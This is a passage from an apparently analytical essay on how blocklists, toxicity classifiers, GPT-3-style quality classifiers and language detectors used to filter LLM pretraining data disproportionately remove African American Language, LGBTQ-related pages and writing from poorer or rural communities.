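The blocklist removed something like 185,000 pages labeled AAL, a large loss in relative terms. But without the list, AAL would still have made up only about a tenth of one percent of the corpus, so the blocklist cannot be the main reason that C4 contains so little of it. Either the crawl contained very little AAL to begin with, or the earlier rules had already removed it. Dodge and colleagues did not measure dialect in the uncleaned version, so we can't tell which from their audit. The quality of the remaining AAL is also a problem. Deas and colleagues had people rate AAL passages left in C4 and other corpora,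 and found that many misrepresent the variety.

The white-aligned label covers almost everything in the corpus that isn't casual speech, so I would not read the 42% as the penalty for writing in AAL.

The largest source in C4 is Google's patent site, and news sites and Wikipedia also rank high. Patents rarely contain obscenities. The gap would probably be smaller if the comparison were with equally casual threads in standard English.

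The classifier and the blocklist also overlap, because both depend on individual words. The N-word spelling on the blocklist is probably much more common in the classifier's African American word list than in its white one. A page that uses the word often is therefore more likely to be labeled AAL, and the blocklist is certain to remove it, whatever its grammar. AAL pages without the word may have been removed much less often than the AAL average. The result still matters for the corpus, because some people use the word in conversational writing.

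### Pages about sex and sexual minorities

Much of what the list removed was not pornography. Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the deleted documents and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual in content. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Some pages in the remaining 69% were hateful or obscene in other ways, so 69% is not the list's error rate.

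They also checked 22 search patterns for identity terms, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "white". For each they calculated the pointwise mutual information between a mention and removal:

$$\mathrm{PMI}=\log\frac{P(\text{mention and removal})}{P(\text{mention})\,P(\text{removal})}$$

A term's score is zero when the blocklist removes pages containing it at the average rate, and positive when it removes them at a higher rate. Terms for sexual orientation scored highest, above those for race and ethnicity. "Heterosexual" was among them, which suggests that these terms scored high partly because they appear on pages about sex.

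Dodge and colleagues then read a random sample of 50 documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was therefore material the rule was meant to catch, but the rest included ordinary writing about gay people, which a model would need in order to associate them with anything besides pornography.

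Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, later applied the same blocklist to Common Crawl sentences that named people with Wikidata entries. The list removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Pornography and celebrity gossip may explain some of that gap.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found that, among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Both rates would be lower if the calculation included sentences that no filter flagged. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the students' figure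 probably overstates how often the filters are wrong.

### The same word in different mouths

The C4 rule deletes any page that contains a blocked word, however the word is used. It removes a news report that quotes a slur and a court ruling that repeats it in a harassment case, along with a comment that uses it to insult someone.

The blocklist also applies regardless of who is speaking. Dodge and colleagues cite research finding that the reclaimed N-word is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, and that rude language can be friendly. If one fan in the basketball thread greets another with the word, the filter removes the whole page, including replies in standard English from people who didn't use the word. Developers can't simply exempt Black writers, because web pages rarely state an author's race, and Dodge and colleagues consider guessing it infeasible and ethically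 questionable.

Bender and Gebru make a similar point about "twink", a gay slang word on the list. Deleting pages that contain it reduces the influence of sites that LGBTQ people built for themselves. It also removes training text in which people reclaim slurs or describe their own groups favorably.

The blocklist also affected T5's vocabulary. Google derived the model's English word pieces from the filtered corpus, so T5 splits "sex" into "s" and "ex".

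Plenty of hostile or sexual writing contains no listed word. Dodge and colleagues mention innuendo and microaggressions, which are small, often indirect slights. All four filters in the 2026 audit passed an advertisement for "camgirls" and sex toys. A developer who uses the list can therefore keep such an advertisement while losing a page on marriage law.

### Why developers still use word lists

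Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web corpora, but blocklists are popular for good reasons. If 31% of the deleted pages were largely sexual, the list kept some nine million such pages out of C4. Bender and Gebru grant that the list may be effective at filtering out pornography, the stereotypes that come with it, and some hate speech. *Negative words can be harmful*, a blog post that calls the list outdated, still describes word lists as convenient and easy to apply to trillions of words.

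A public list is also transparent, because anyone can read its 400 entries, object to one and work out exactly why the filter removed a page. That is harder with learned toxicity scores, and impossible when a developer discloses nothing. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most recent developers do not release their filtering scripts. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 were among those that described no filtering of harmful pretraining text. Outsiders could measure C4's effect on AAL because Google had published the filtering rules.

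Word lists were still in use in 2026, when *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* included toxic keyword dictionaries among popular filtering mechanisms. *From Data to Device* used the German and English versions of Shutterstock's list but deleted a page only if more than 0.5% of its words were listed, so a 1,000-word thread could contain five listed words and stay in the corpus. This filter still takes little compute and fixes the worst problem with long pages, but it could still delete a short, friendly exchange that uses a reclaimed word twice.

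*Olmo 3* and some other projects look for banned words or parts of words in the web address instead of the text. *FLUX* checks addresses against three lists, which removed 3,284 documents in one test, while about nine million were removed for having too few words. A curse in a comment doesn't trigger this kind of check, but matching parts of words can wrongly flag addresses that contain names like Essex.

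The list can also help people inspect a corpus without deleting anything. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) used it to search the training data of Apertus, a Swiss open model, for obscene terms. A match in such a search is a reason to read the page before deciding what to do with it.

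## Toxicity classifiers trained on crowd labels

A toxicity classifier learns from whole comments that people have rated, so unlike a word list, it can in principle accept a court ruling that quotes a slur and flag an insult made of ordinary words. But several classifiers from the late 2010s also learned to treat African American Language (AAL) as a sign of offense, because raters had often labeled AAL comments in the training data as offensive.

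### From ratings to a score

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect comments, often from Twitter or Wikipedia discussion pages. They pay crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, to label each comment as offensive or not, and usually combine several workers' answers into one label by majority vote. They then train a model to predict these labels. The model gives new text a score between 0 and 1, and whoever uses the classifier picks a threshold above which text counts as toxic.

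Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, became the standard tool of this kind. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes inconsistencies in its design and use. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that was both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its raters could mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. Jigsaw also scaled the scores as if half of all text were toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object. Researchers often used 0.7 as their threshold anyway, and many did not report their threshold.

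### How a dialect marker becomes a warning sign

The simplest classifiers give each word a weight that depends on how much more common it is in offensive comments than in harmless ones:

$$w=\log\frac{P(\text{word}\mid\text{offensive})}{P(\text{word}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of offensive and harmless comments, and "finna", an AAL word for "about to", appears in 60 of the offensive ones and 20 of the harmless ones. Its weight is log 3, which means that each appearance triples the odds of offense. Now someone writes a friendly message whose other words put those odds at 1 to 19, or 5%. If the message contains three AAL words with this weight, the odds rise 27-fold:

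$$\frac{1}{19}\times 27\approx 1.42,\qquad \frac{1.42}{1+1.42}\approx 0.59$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the message, although nothing in it is rude. Even if nobody in the training set used "finna" as an insult, the classifier may have learned to associate it with toxicity because it appeared near swear words or because the raters disliked the dialect. Larger classifiers also consider word order, but they learn from the same correlations.

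In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for such correlations in two collections of rated tweets that researchers often used for training, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of 100,000. They ran the dialect-alignment classifier on each tweet and compared its African American output with the crowd's labels. The correlation was 0.42 with "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

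The way the tweets were chosen probably explains some of this. The smaller collection came from searching Twitter for terms in a hate speech database, and crowd workers labeled 77% of the results offensive. A search like that finds AAL tweets that contain swear words or reclaimed slurs and misses those about everyday topics such as dinner, so the classifier is trained on little harmless AAL.

A single word could also have produced the pattern, as the reclaimed N-word may have done in the C4 audit. Sap and colleagues tested this by removing the tweets that contained a given word, one word at a time. Without the reclaimed N-word, the correlation between AAL and "hateful" in the larger collection fell from 0.14 to 0.05, but the correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, to 0.38. Almost all the other correlations also held up. This is good evidence that no single word was responsible, though several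 swear words together might have been.

They then trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it flagged tweets that the crowd had not put in that category.

| Training data | False label | AAL tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The table measures errors against the crowd's labels, so these errors add to any bias in the labels themselves. The classifiers also failed to flag tweets that the crowd had called offensive or hateful more often when the tweets were white-aligned. The classifier trained on the smaller collection missed 7.9% of these white-aligned tweets, but only 1.1% of the AAL ones.

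On 56 million other tweets, the same classifier gave AAL tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. The gap was smaller among users who had reported their own race, with averages of 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. Sap and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect. Still, they compared tweets with tweets, which is fairer than comparing casual threads with patents, as the C4 audit in effect did.

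Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of rated tweets for *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). Davidson and Weber had a personal stake in the question because they had helped build the smaller collection. According to a summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), all five classifiers labelled AAL tweets abusive at substantially higher rates.

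Perspective had a similar problem. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, though AAL speakers understand the second sentence as harmless. Its scores correlated with AAL at 0.45 on the larger collection but at only 0.06 on a random sample of ordinary tweets. The lower figure suggests that collections built around abuse exaggerate the problem for everyday writing. It does not show that the scores were fair to AAL users, since a correlation can be small simply because AAL tweets are uncommon.

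### What the raters knew and believed

If raters misread AAL, telling them about the dialect might help. Sap and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for crowd work, using 1,351 tweets and collecting five ratings per tweet in each condition. One group of workers saw only the tweet, another saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. About three quarters of the workers were white.

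Workers who saw only the tweet rated AAL tweets as potentially offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. That fell to 33.1% among workers told the dialect and 30.1% among those told the author's likely race. For whether the tweets offended the workers themselves, the figures were 26.9%, 23.2% and 18.0%, and only the drop among those told the likely race was statistically significant.

I would not attribute these drops only to knowing the dialect. The instructions for the second and third groups also told workers that certain words, such as the reclaimed N-word, are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them. Workers may have changed their answers because they had learned something about AAL, were following instructions, or did not want to seem prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. The reason may not matter much to a developer who wants better labels, but better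 labels would not fix a collection that contains hardly any harmless AAL.

In 2022, Sap and other researchers studied how raters' own attitudes related to their toxicity ratings. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAL as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on the majority vote of such raters would be more likely to flag Black writers' language and to miss abuse directed at them. Outsiders cannot tell how far this affected Perspective, because Jigsaw never documented who its raters were.

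### Tests since 2025

The 2019 studies describe classifiers that few developers would choose today. Newer tests have found the same bias in some tools but not others.

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on comments released by Jigsaw, on 10,000 tweets in AAL and 10,000 in standard English, as labeled by the dialect-alignment classifier. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAL and 0.15 for standard English. Raising the threshold reduced flags for both groups, but AAL tweets were flagged more often at every threshold between the extremes. The median AAL tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must account for most of the gap. Ghimire counted every flag as a mistake, although some of the 20,000 tweets were probably offensive.

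*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and content about Black people, often relying on words such as "black", but missed hateful messages that used coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. These results show how the services respond to what a message mentions, not to the dialect it is written in.

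The most direct recent comparison of dialects comes from filters for image generators. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful image requests in five varieties of English. An open filter called NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in AAL and 43.8% in Chicano English. It did not penalize every departure from standard English, since it flagged Indian English at about the same rate and Jamaican English only 8.0% of the time. Random typos that changed the filter's input about as much as the dialects did made almost no difference to how often it flagged harmless requests.

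OpenAI's moderation service, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the hate-speech filter for ChatGPT, flagged about 0.2% of harmless requests in standard English and no more than that in AAL. It caught a smaller share of harmful requests in AAL (26.9%) than in standard English (30.0%). Because the filter flags so little, a gap on harmless text would be hard to detect, and the result might change at a stricter setting.

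The rewritten requests are a weak point because no native speakers checked them. In one, a boy on a skateboard is described as "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and the request's toxicity score rises from 0.05 to 0.92. That wording is a poor reason to block an image, but a machine produced it, so it may not reflect how AAL speakers write.

Kim and colleagues also trained a filter of the same design as NSFW-T on standard English alone. Its false-alarm rates on the five dialects differed from its standard English rate by 11.5 percentage points on average, but the gap shrank to 0.1 points when dialect examples made up 1% of the training data. The same language model wrote the training and test examples, and the filters' near-perfect accuracy suggests that the test was easy, so a filter would probably need more than 1% to close the gap on real AAL.

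Older evidence also suggests that examples of harmless use matter. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which four classifiers handled friendly swearing almost perfectly but correctly recognized only 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs as harmless. The classifiers had probably seen many examples of friendly swearing in training, but far fewer of slurs used affectionately.

Much less is known about guard models, the language models that screen chatbot users' messages and the replies they receive. Sabadin and colleagues tested two current guard models and three other systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless look-alikes. The study compared languages rather than dialects, and published tests of guard models on AAL are hard to find.

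### Toxicity scores as a pretraining filter

Developers used Perspective to filter training data as well as comments. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found 29 that filtered training data with it, including work by Google and DeepMind. Other developers trained their own classifiers. Stranisci and Hardmeier list Qwen, Gemma and Dolma, the corpus behind an early Olmo model, among the projects that used one. They describe Dolma's developers as a rare team that checked its toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

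These classifiers may remove less text than word lists do. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment on sentences that name people, Perspective removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of sentences, depending on the person's gender and origin, and two other classifiers removed less than 1%. These rates were well below the Shutterstock word list's rate for any group. However, the experiment did not measure dialect, and sentences about people with Wikidata entries are a poor proxy for informal writing such as a basketball thread.

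Perspective was also badly suited to whole web pages because it scored only the first 501 characters of each input. A developer who submitted the whole basketball thread at once would have kept or discarded it based only on its opening posts.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The announcement cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers users no help in moving to another. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat a filtering run that depended on it. Repeating one was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can still study it. They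 also warn that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

Apertus, the Swiss open model, has one of the best-documented toxicity filters in current use. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built separate classifiers for nine languages, including English. They started with texts that PleIAs, a French AI company, had published with scores for five kinds of harm, such as religious bias and violence. Toxic examples were scarce, so they counted any text with a total score above zero as toxic, then used equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples. They used an existing language model to turn each document into a list of numbers and trained a small network to predict the label from those numbers. They then removed the 5% of documents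 in each language with the highest predicted toxicity.

Removing a fixed share of pages is simple, but it removes the same amount of text however much of it is harmful. If 1% of English pages were toxic, at least four fifths of the pages removed would be harmless, and any bias in the scores would affect which ones. Hernández-Cano and colleagues show how scores are distributed in each language but report no test on dialects. They have released the classifiers, so other researchers could run one.

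The filter also affected less of the English text than one might infer from the 5% figure. Hernández-Cano and colleagues exempted two collections that an educational-quality classifier had already selected, and one of these supplied the English web text for the first third of the larger model's training. For that text, whether AAL was included depended on the educational classifier instead.

### The case for filtering, and Meta's case against

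Developers have good reason to filter out abuse, because a model trained on it learns to produce it. Much of the abuse on the web targets the same groups whose writing the classifiers misjudge. Black users gain little from a corpus that keeps more AAL if it also keeps more racist harassment.

Meta chose to filter Llama 2's pretraining data only lightly. In their 2023 report, the model's developers wrote that they wanted it to remain useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and that heavy filtering can cause accidental "demographic erasure". They relied mostly on later training to make the model safe. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 experiment that gives the first reason some support, as toxicity filtering made models worse at recognizing toxic text.

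Developers can detect toxic text without deleting it. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that the developers of Llama 3 did this and used the results in later safety work. This approach keeps a friendly AAL thread in the corpus even if the classifier misjudges it. The misjudgment could still do harm if developers use the same scores to teach the finished model what to avoid.

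## The GPT-3 quality classifier tested on school newspapers

A quality classifier scores a page by what kind of text it resembles, so it can discard a page that contains nothing rude. OpenAI built an influential one for GPT-3 in 2020. In 2022, researchers rebuilt it and ran it on American high school newspapers. The articles it scored highest tended to come from large schools in wealthy, educated, urban areas.

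### How OpenAI scored the crawl

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe the filter in a short appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained a classifier to distinguish examples of good text from raw Common Crawl. The good examples came from Wikipedia, books found on the web, and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to.

The classifier is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. A program splits a page into words and counts them, using a technique called hashing to fit any vocabulary into a fixed number of slots. The classifier multiplies each slot's count $c_j$ by a learned weight $w_j$, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

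$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j c_j)}}$$

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what an ideal classifier of this type measures. If it trains on equal amounts of both collections, a page's score depends only on how probable the page is in each:

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}$$

A word therefore lowers a page's score if it is rarer in the reference corpus than in the crawl, not just because it is rare. Suppose a word from African American Language (AAL) appears once per million words in the reference corpus and four times per million in the crawl. If words occurred independently, each use would cut the page's odds of looking "good" to a quarter, so one use would lower a score of 0.5 to 0.2.

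A distinctive word such as "finna" could change a page's score a lot. Grammar matters much less, because leaving out the copula barely changes the page's word counts.

OpenAI didn't use a simple cutoff. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus its score. Brown and colleagues give this rule as a line of code for NumPy, a common programming library, whose version of the distribution starts at zero. The chance that a draw exceeds $x$ is $(1+x)^{-\alpha}$. OpenAI set $\alpha$ to 9, so

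$$P(\text{keep})=\bigl(1+(1-s)\bigr)^{-9}=(2-s)^{-9}$$

| Classifier score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.55 | 3.5% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% |

Brown and colleagues wanted some text unlike the reference corpus, so they used a random draw that keeps a few low-scoring pages. But the rule also magnifies small differences in score. A page that scores 0.55 is over a third more likely to be kept than one that scores 0.5.

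OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text and finished with 570 gigabytes, which Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, describes as discarding about 98.7% of the data. *The Pile* (2021), which documents an open corpus, tried the same rule with a similar classifier and found that an $\alpha$ of 9 would keep 6% of pages. It used an $\alpha$ of 3 instead, which kept 24%. Different classifiers and OpenAI's removal of duplicates may explain part of the gap between the 1.3% OpenAI kept and the 6% in *The Pile*'s test.

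The reference text also went directly into GPT-3's training data. Filtered Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix, and the rest was mostly WebText and books, with 3% from Wikipedia. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but covered less than half of the filtered crawl. Even with a perfectly fair filter, about 40% of the mix would have come from the reference collections, so the classifier alone can't account for the model's habits.

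### Who writes the reference corpora

Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) cites a survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, in which 80% of Wikipedia editors worldwide identified as male and 14% as women. In the United States, women make up about 16% to 18% of editors. When the foundation first asked American editors about race a few years earlier, it found Black and Hispanic people "severely underrepresented" and white and Asian American people overrepresented, according to Wiki Education's *Changing the face of Wikipedia* (2021).

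Reddit users' links and votes decided which pages went into WebText, though the users mostly did not write those pages. Bender and Gebru cite a 2016 survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. The survey is now a decade old, but it was done fairly close to the time when users were choosing WebText's links.

These imbalances affect which subjects Wikipedia covers more than which dialect it uses. A new Black editor may write about neglected people and places, but will do so in standard English, because other editors would revise anything else. A more diverse group of editors would therefore do little to raise the scores of pages in AAL. To raise them, developers would need to add a different kind of text, such as conversation, to the reference corpus.

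### Articles from 1,410 high schools

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied whose writing a filter like this scores highly. OpenAI had not released its classifier, so they trained their own from the published description. They collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools.

School newspapers suit the question well because the writers are all teenagers working in roughly the same genre, and researchers can match each school's address to public data on the area.

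The researchers fitted a regression to data from 968 of the schools to estimate how the score changes with each characteristic of a school or its area while the others are held fixed. Scores were lower where more of the population was rural, and higher where more adults had degrees, homes cost more and the school had more pupils.

The regression's R-squared was 0.14, meaning that all these characteristics together accounted for 14% of the variation in scores between schools. A school's score was therefore a poor guide to whether its pupils were rich. Still, OpenAI had no reason to want a filter that scored writing higher when pupils lived near expensive houses, and the pattern held after allowing for the school's size and how rural its area was.

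The main statistical model leaves out race, but the appendix has one model that adds it and another that adds the Republican share of the vote. Neither can cleanly separate race or politics from class, because in the United States both are correlated with home values, education and population density. A sample of 968 schools is also small for telling their effects apart.

The researchers also looked at which features of the articles were associated with high scores. Subject mattered more than style. Articles about national politics and sports scored higher than those about everyday school life. Longer articles also scored higher, and articles that used "I" or "you" scored lower. A thread about a basketball game would probably score higher because of its subject but lower because its posts are short and chatty.

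Topic may explain part of the difference between schools too. If pupils at large urban schools write more about elections and those at small rural schools write more about homecoming, the scores will differ even if both groups write equally well. The filter would then be less biased against rural pupils' style than the scores suggest, but it would still remove more of their writing.

### Other standards of quality

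Newspapers at wealthy schools may simply be better, since these schools can often afford a journalism teacher who has time to edit. Gururangan and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with three other standards to see whether the scores track a recognizable form of merit.

The classifier gave similar scores to news from reliable and unreliable outlets, so its scores were a poor measure of accuracy. This is unsurprising because the classifier counts words, and a false story about the Senate uses much the same vocabulary as a true one.

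They next tested the classifier on essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for people who grew up speaking other languages. The correlation between the examiners' marks and the classifier's scores was 0.12, so the marks account for about 1.4% of the variation in scores. That is very weak agreement for a score meant to measure quality. Exam essays by language learners are very different from journalism, though, and a classifier might do better at ranking professional prose.

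When tested on Pulitzer Prize-winning works, the classifier gave poetry and drama low scores. A play consists mostly of people talking, which makes it look more like a message board than like an encyclopedia.

A defender of the filter could reply that OpenAI wanted text that would make a better model, not text with truth or literary merit. Some evidence supports the classifier by that standard. Brown and colleagues report that the filtering improved their models' predictions on a range of other text, though they give few details. Gao tested a similar filter more carefully. He trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text, filtered at six strengths that discarded between 41% and 93% of pages. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first, then fell.

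Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimize for it. A mild filter removes a lot of gibberish, but once the gibberish is gone, a stricter filter selects among readable pages by how closely they resemble the reference corpus. Gao checked this by measuring the share of surviving pages that resembled books. If the classifier recognized good writing in general, that share should have risen as the filter became stricter, but it held steady until about 60% of pages were removed and then dropped sharply.

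Nait Saada and colleagues reached a related conclusion with newer reference corpora. They argue that the classifier measures something closer to similarity of style or subject than to quality. Stricter filtering usually improved their models' accuracy on school science questions, but it often made the models worse at predicting the reference text itself. They explain that a page must be unlike the crawl as well as like the reference corpus to score high, so much of the benefit comes from removing the crawl's typical junk.

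*Dolma* (2024), which documents the corpus behind an early Olmo model, provides further evidence that resembling Wikipedia and being free of junk are separate things. It used scores that sort pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia, and about 22% of pages counted as high quality, 28% as medium and 50% as low. These proportions stayed the same after simple rules had removed badly formed pages, which surprised the corpus's developers. If "low quality" had mostly meant junk, removing junk should have shrunk that group's share.

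This evidence supports using such a classifier to remove pages that almost no one would want. It gives much less support to using one as OpenAI did, to discard most of the crawl, which required ranking large amounts of ordinary writing.

### What the newspapers say about dialect

The school study does not directly show that quality filters remove dialects, though it is often cited as evidence that they do. Pupils write for a school newspaper in standard English, or something close to it, and teachers often correct their submissions. An AAL-speaking pupil covering a basketball game will probably write "She is the captain", however they would say it to a friend. The study therefore holds dialect nearly constant and finds that scores still vary by class and region.

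This may make the classifier more likely to remove dialect, since AAL differs from the reference corpus in vocabulary and spelling as well as in subject. If the classifier gives lower scores to the standard English of rural pupils, it may score a thread in AAL even lower. That prediction still needs testing on AAL itself. Deas and colleagues included classifiers of this type among the 16 filters in their audit.

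The finding fits better with Bourdieu's point that far more people respect the standard language than master it. The filter gives higher scores to writing by pupils whose schools and families gave them more practice in the approved style. This is a form of inequality, but a different one from a penalty on habitual *be*.

The sample probably leaves out many of the poorest schools, because a school needs some money and a willing teacher to put a newspaper online. Including them might reveal a larger gap. The data on education and home values also describe the surrounding area rather than the pupils who wrote the articles, and this kind of mismatch usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is.

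Each effect is modest, but a small disadvantage in classifier score can become a considerable one in the training data, at least when a developer filters as hard as OpenAI did. The study measured scores, but the sampling rule also affects which pages enter the corpus. Near the middle of the scale, a 0.05 difference in score leads to a difference of more than a third in the number of surviving pages.

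### Whether every selection is ideological

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues argue from their results that privileging any corpus as high quality means adopting a language ideology. Replacing Wikipedia with a better corpus would not solve the problem, because any choice reflects a view about whose language is worth learning from. They therefore ask developers to disclose and justify what they include and exclude.

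A developer who calls one set of pages "high quality" expresses a language ideology in Silverstein's sense, because the label reflects a belief about how people should use language. Training on the raw crawl would not avoid the problem, since the crawl over-represents people with the time, money and confidence to publish online.

The claim is less useful as a criticism because it applies equally to every corpus. Deleting pages of repeated search terms and deleting AAL are both selections, but only the second looks like *standard* language ideology. The school study suggests a preference by class and region, but it does not compare standard with vernacular writing.

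The word "quality" is also misleading because it suggests that a page with a low score is badly written. "Reference similarity score" would be an accurate name for the classifier's output. The name does not affect which pages the filter keeps, but "quality" makes the choice of reference texts harder to notice, so people are less likely to ask for a justification.

### Developers who did without a classifier

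Some developers worried about dialects before the school study appeared. DeepMind introduced its Gopher model in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which explains why it did not train a classifier on a "gold" set such as Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit. Doing so, its developers feared, could favor a certain demographic or "erase certain dialects or sociolects". (A sociolect is the variety of a social group.)

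DeepMind used simple rules instead. For example, a page needed between 50 and 100,000 words and had to contain at least two of eight common words such as "the" and "with". AAL passes that second test as easily as standard English does. DeepMind used Google's SafeSearch to remove explicit pages because word lists had disproportionately removed harmless writing associated with minority groups. Its developers still judged the quality of text, complaining that social media posts can lack "context, coherence, or substance", and the 50-word minimum will have removed many short exchanges.

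Gopher was trained without a quality classifier, but it still did worse on AAL. DeepMind tested models from 44 million to 280 billion parameters on the tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had collected. Every model predicted the African American-aligned tweets less accurately than the white-aligned ones. Larger models were better at both, but the gap did not close. DeepMind had no version of Gopher trained on classifier-filtered data for comparison, so the test cannot rule out that a classifier would have widened the gap. The gap may exist because Gopher's sources contained so little AAL. About half of the training data came from books, news, code and other collections outside DeepMind's own web crawl.

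Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, made "neutral filtering" one of their design principles. To avoid adding "undesirable biases", they used no machine-learned filters except a language detector. They support this choice by citing the C4 audit and a study of detoxification, not the school newspaper study. Their choice is therefore better evidence of a general worry about learned filters than of the school newspaper study's influence.

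Simple rules are not fully neutral. After the pipeline filtered documents by web address and language, 48% of the originals remained. Further rules reduced that to 23%, and removing duplicates left a little over a tenth. One rule stripped out lines such as "3 likes" and deleted the whole document if doing so removed more than 5% of it. A message board with a counter under every post might well be deleted, whatever dialect its users write in.

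But the models trained on this corpus beat models trained on the Pile and matched GPT-3 in Penedo and colleagues' own tests, which suggests that developers at the time did not need a quality classifier to build a competitive model. *Dolma* also went without one a year later, citing the arguments made for Gopher and Falcon. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists all three projects and calls it an open question whether quality filters are beneficial.

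Most developers have since decided to use quality classifiers. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared a reconstruction of GPT-3's reference corpus with newer ones, and trained its final filter on examples of instructions and Reddit explanations. The Allen Institute, which had made Dolma without a quality classifier, used one for *Olmo 3*. Penedo later helped build FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier scores pages for educational value. The new definition of quality has not entirely replaced the old one, since *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its score on such a classifier.

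## Language detectors and ten filters tested on ten million websites

The developers of Falcon feared bias, so they avoided all learned filters except the language detector. But a detector can also discard English unlike its training data, although most people think of it as sorting pages rather than judging them. The largest study of such effects ran four detectors and six quality filters on pages from 10.3 million websites. The detectors gave lower scores to English pages from Asia, while most of the quality classifiers did not.

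### How a detector scores a page

Detectors rely mostly on short runs of letters, such as "th" and "ing" in English. A simple kind of detector treats each fragment $f_i$ of a page as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the pieces together for every language $L$ it knows:

$$P(\text{English}\mid\text{page})=\frac{P(\text{English})\prod_i P(f_i\mid\text{English})}{\sum_L P(L)\prod_i P(f_i\mid L)}$$

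Suppose there is one rival language, equally likely at the start, and each fragment is 1.5 times as common in English as in the rival. Five fragments give odds of $1.5^5\approx 7.6$ to 1 in favor of English, or a score of 0.88. Twenty fragments give a score above 0.999. A short reply in ordinary English could therefore fail the 0.99 threshold that C4 used because it contains too few fragments.

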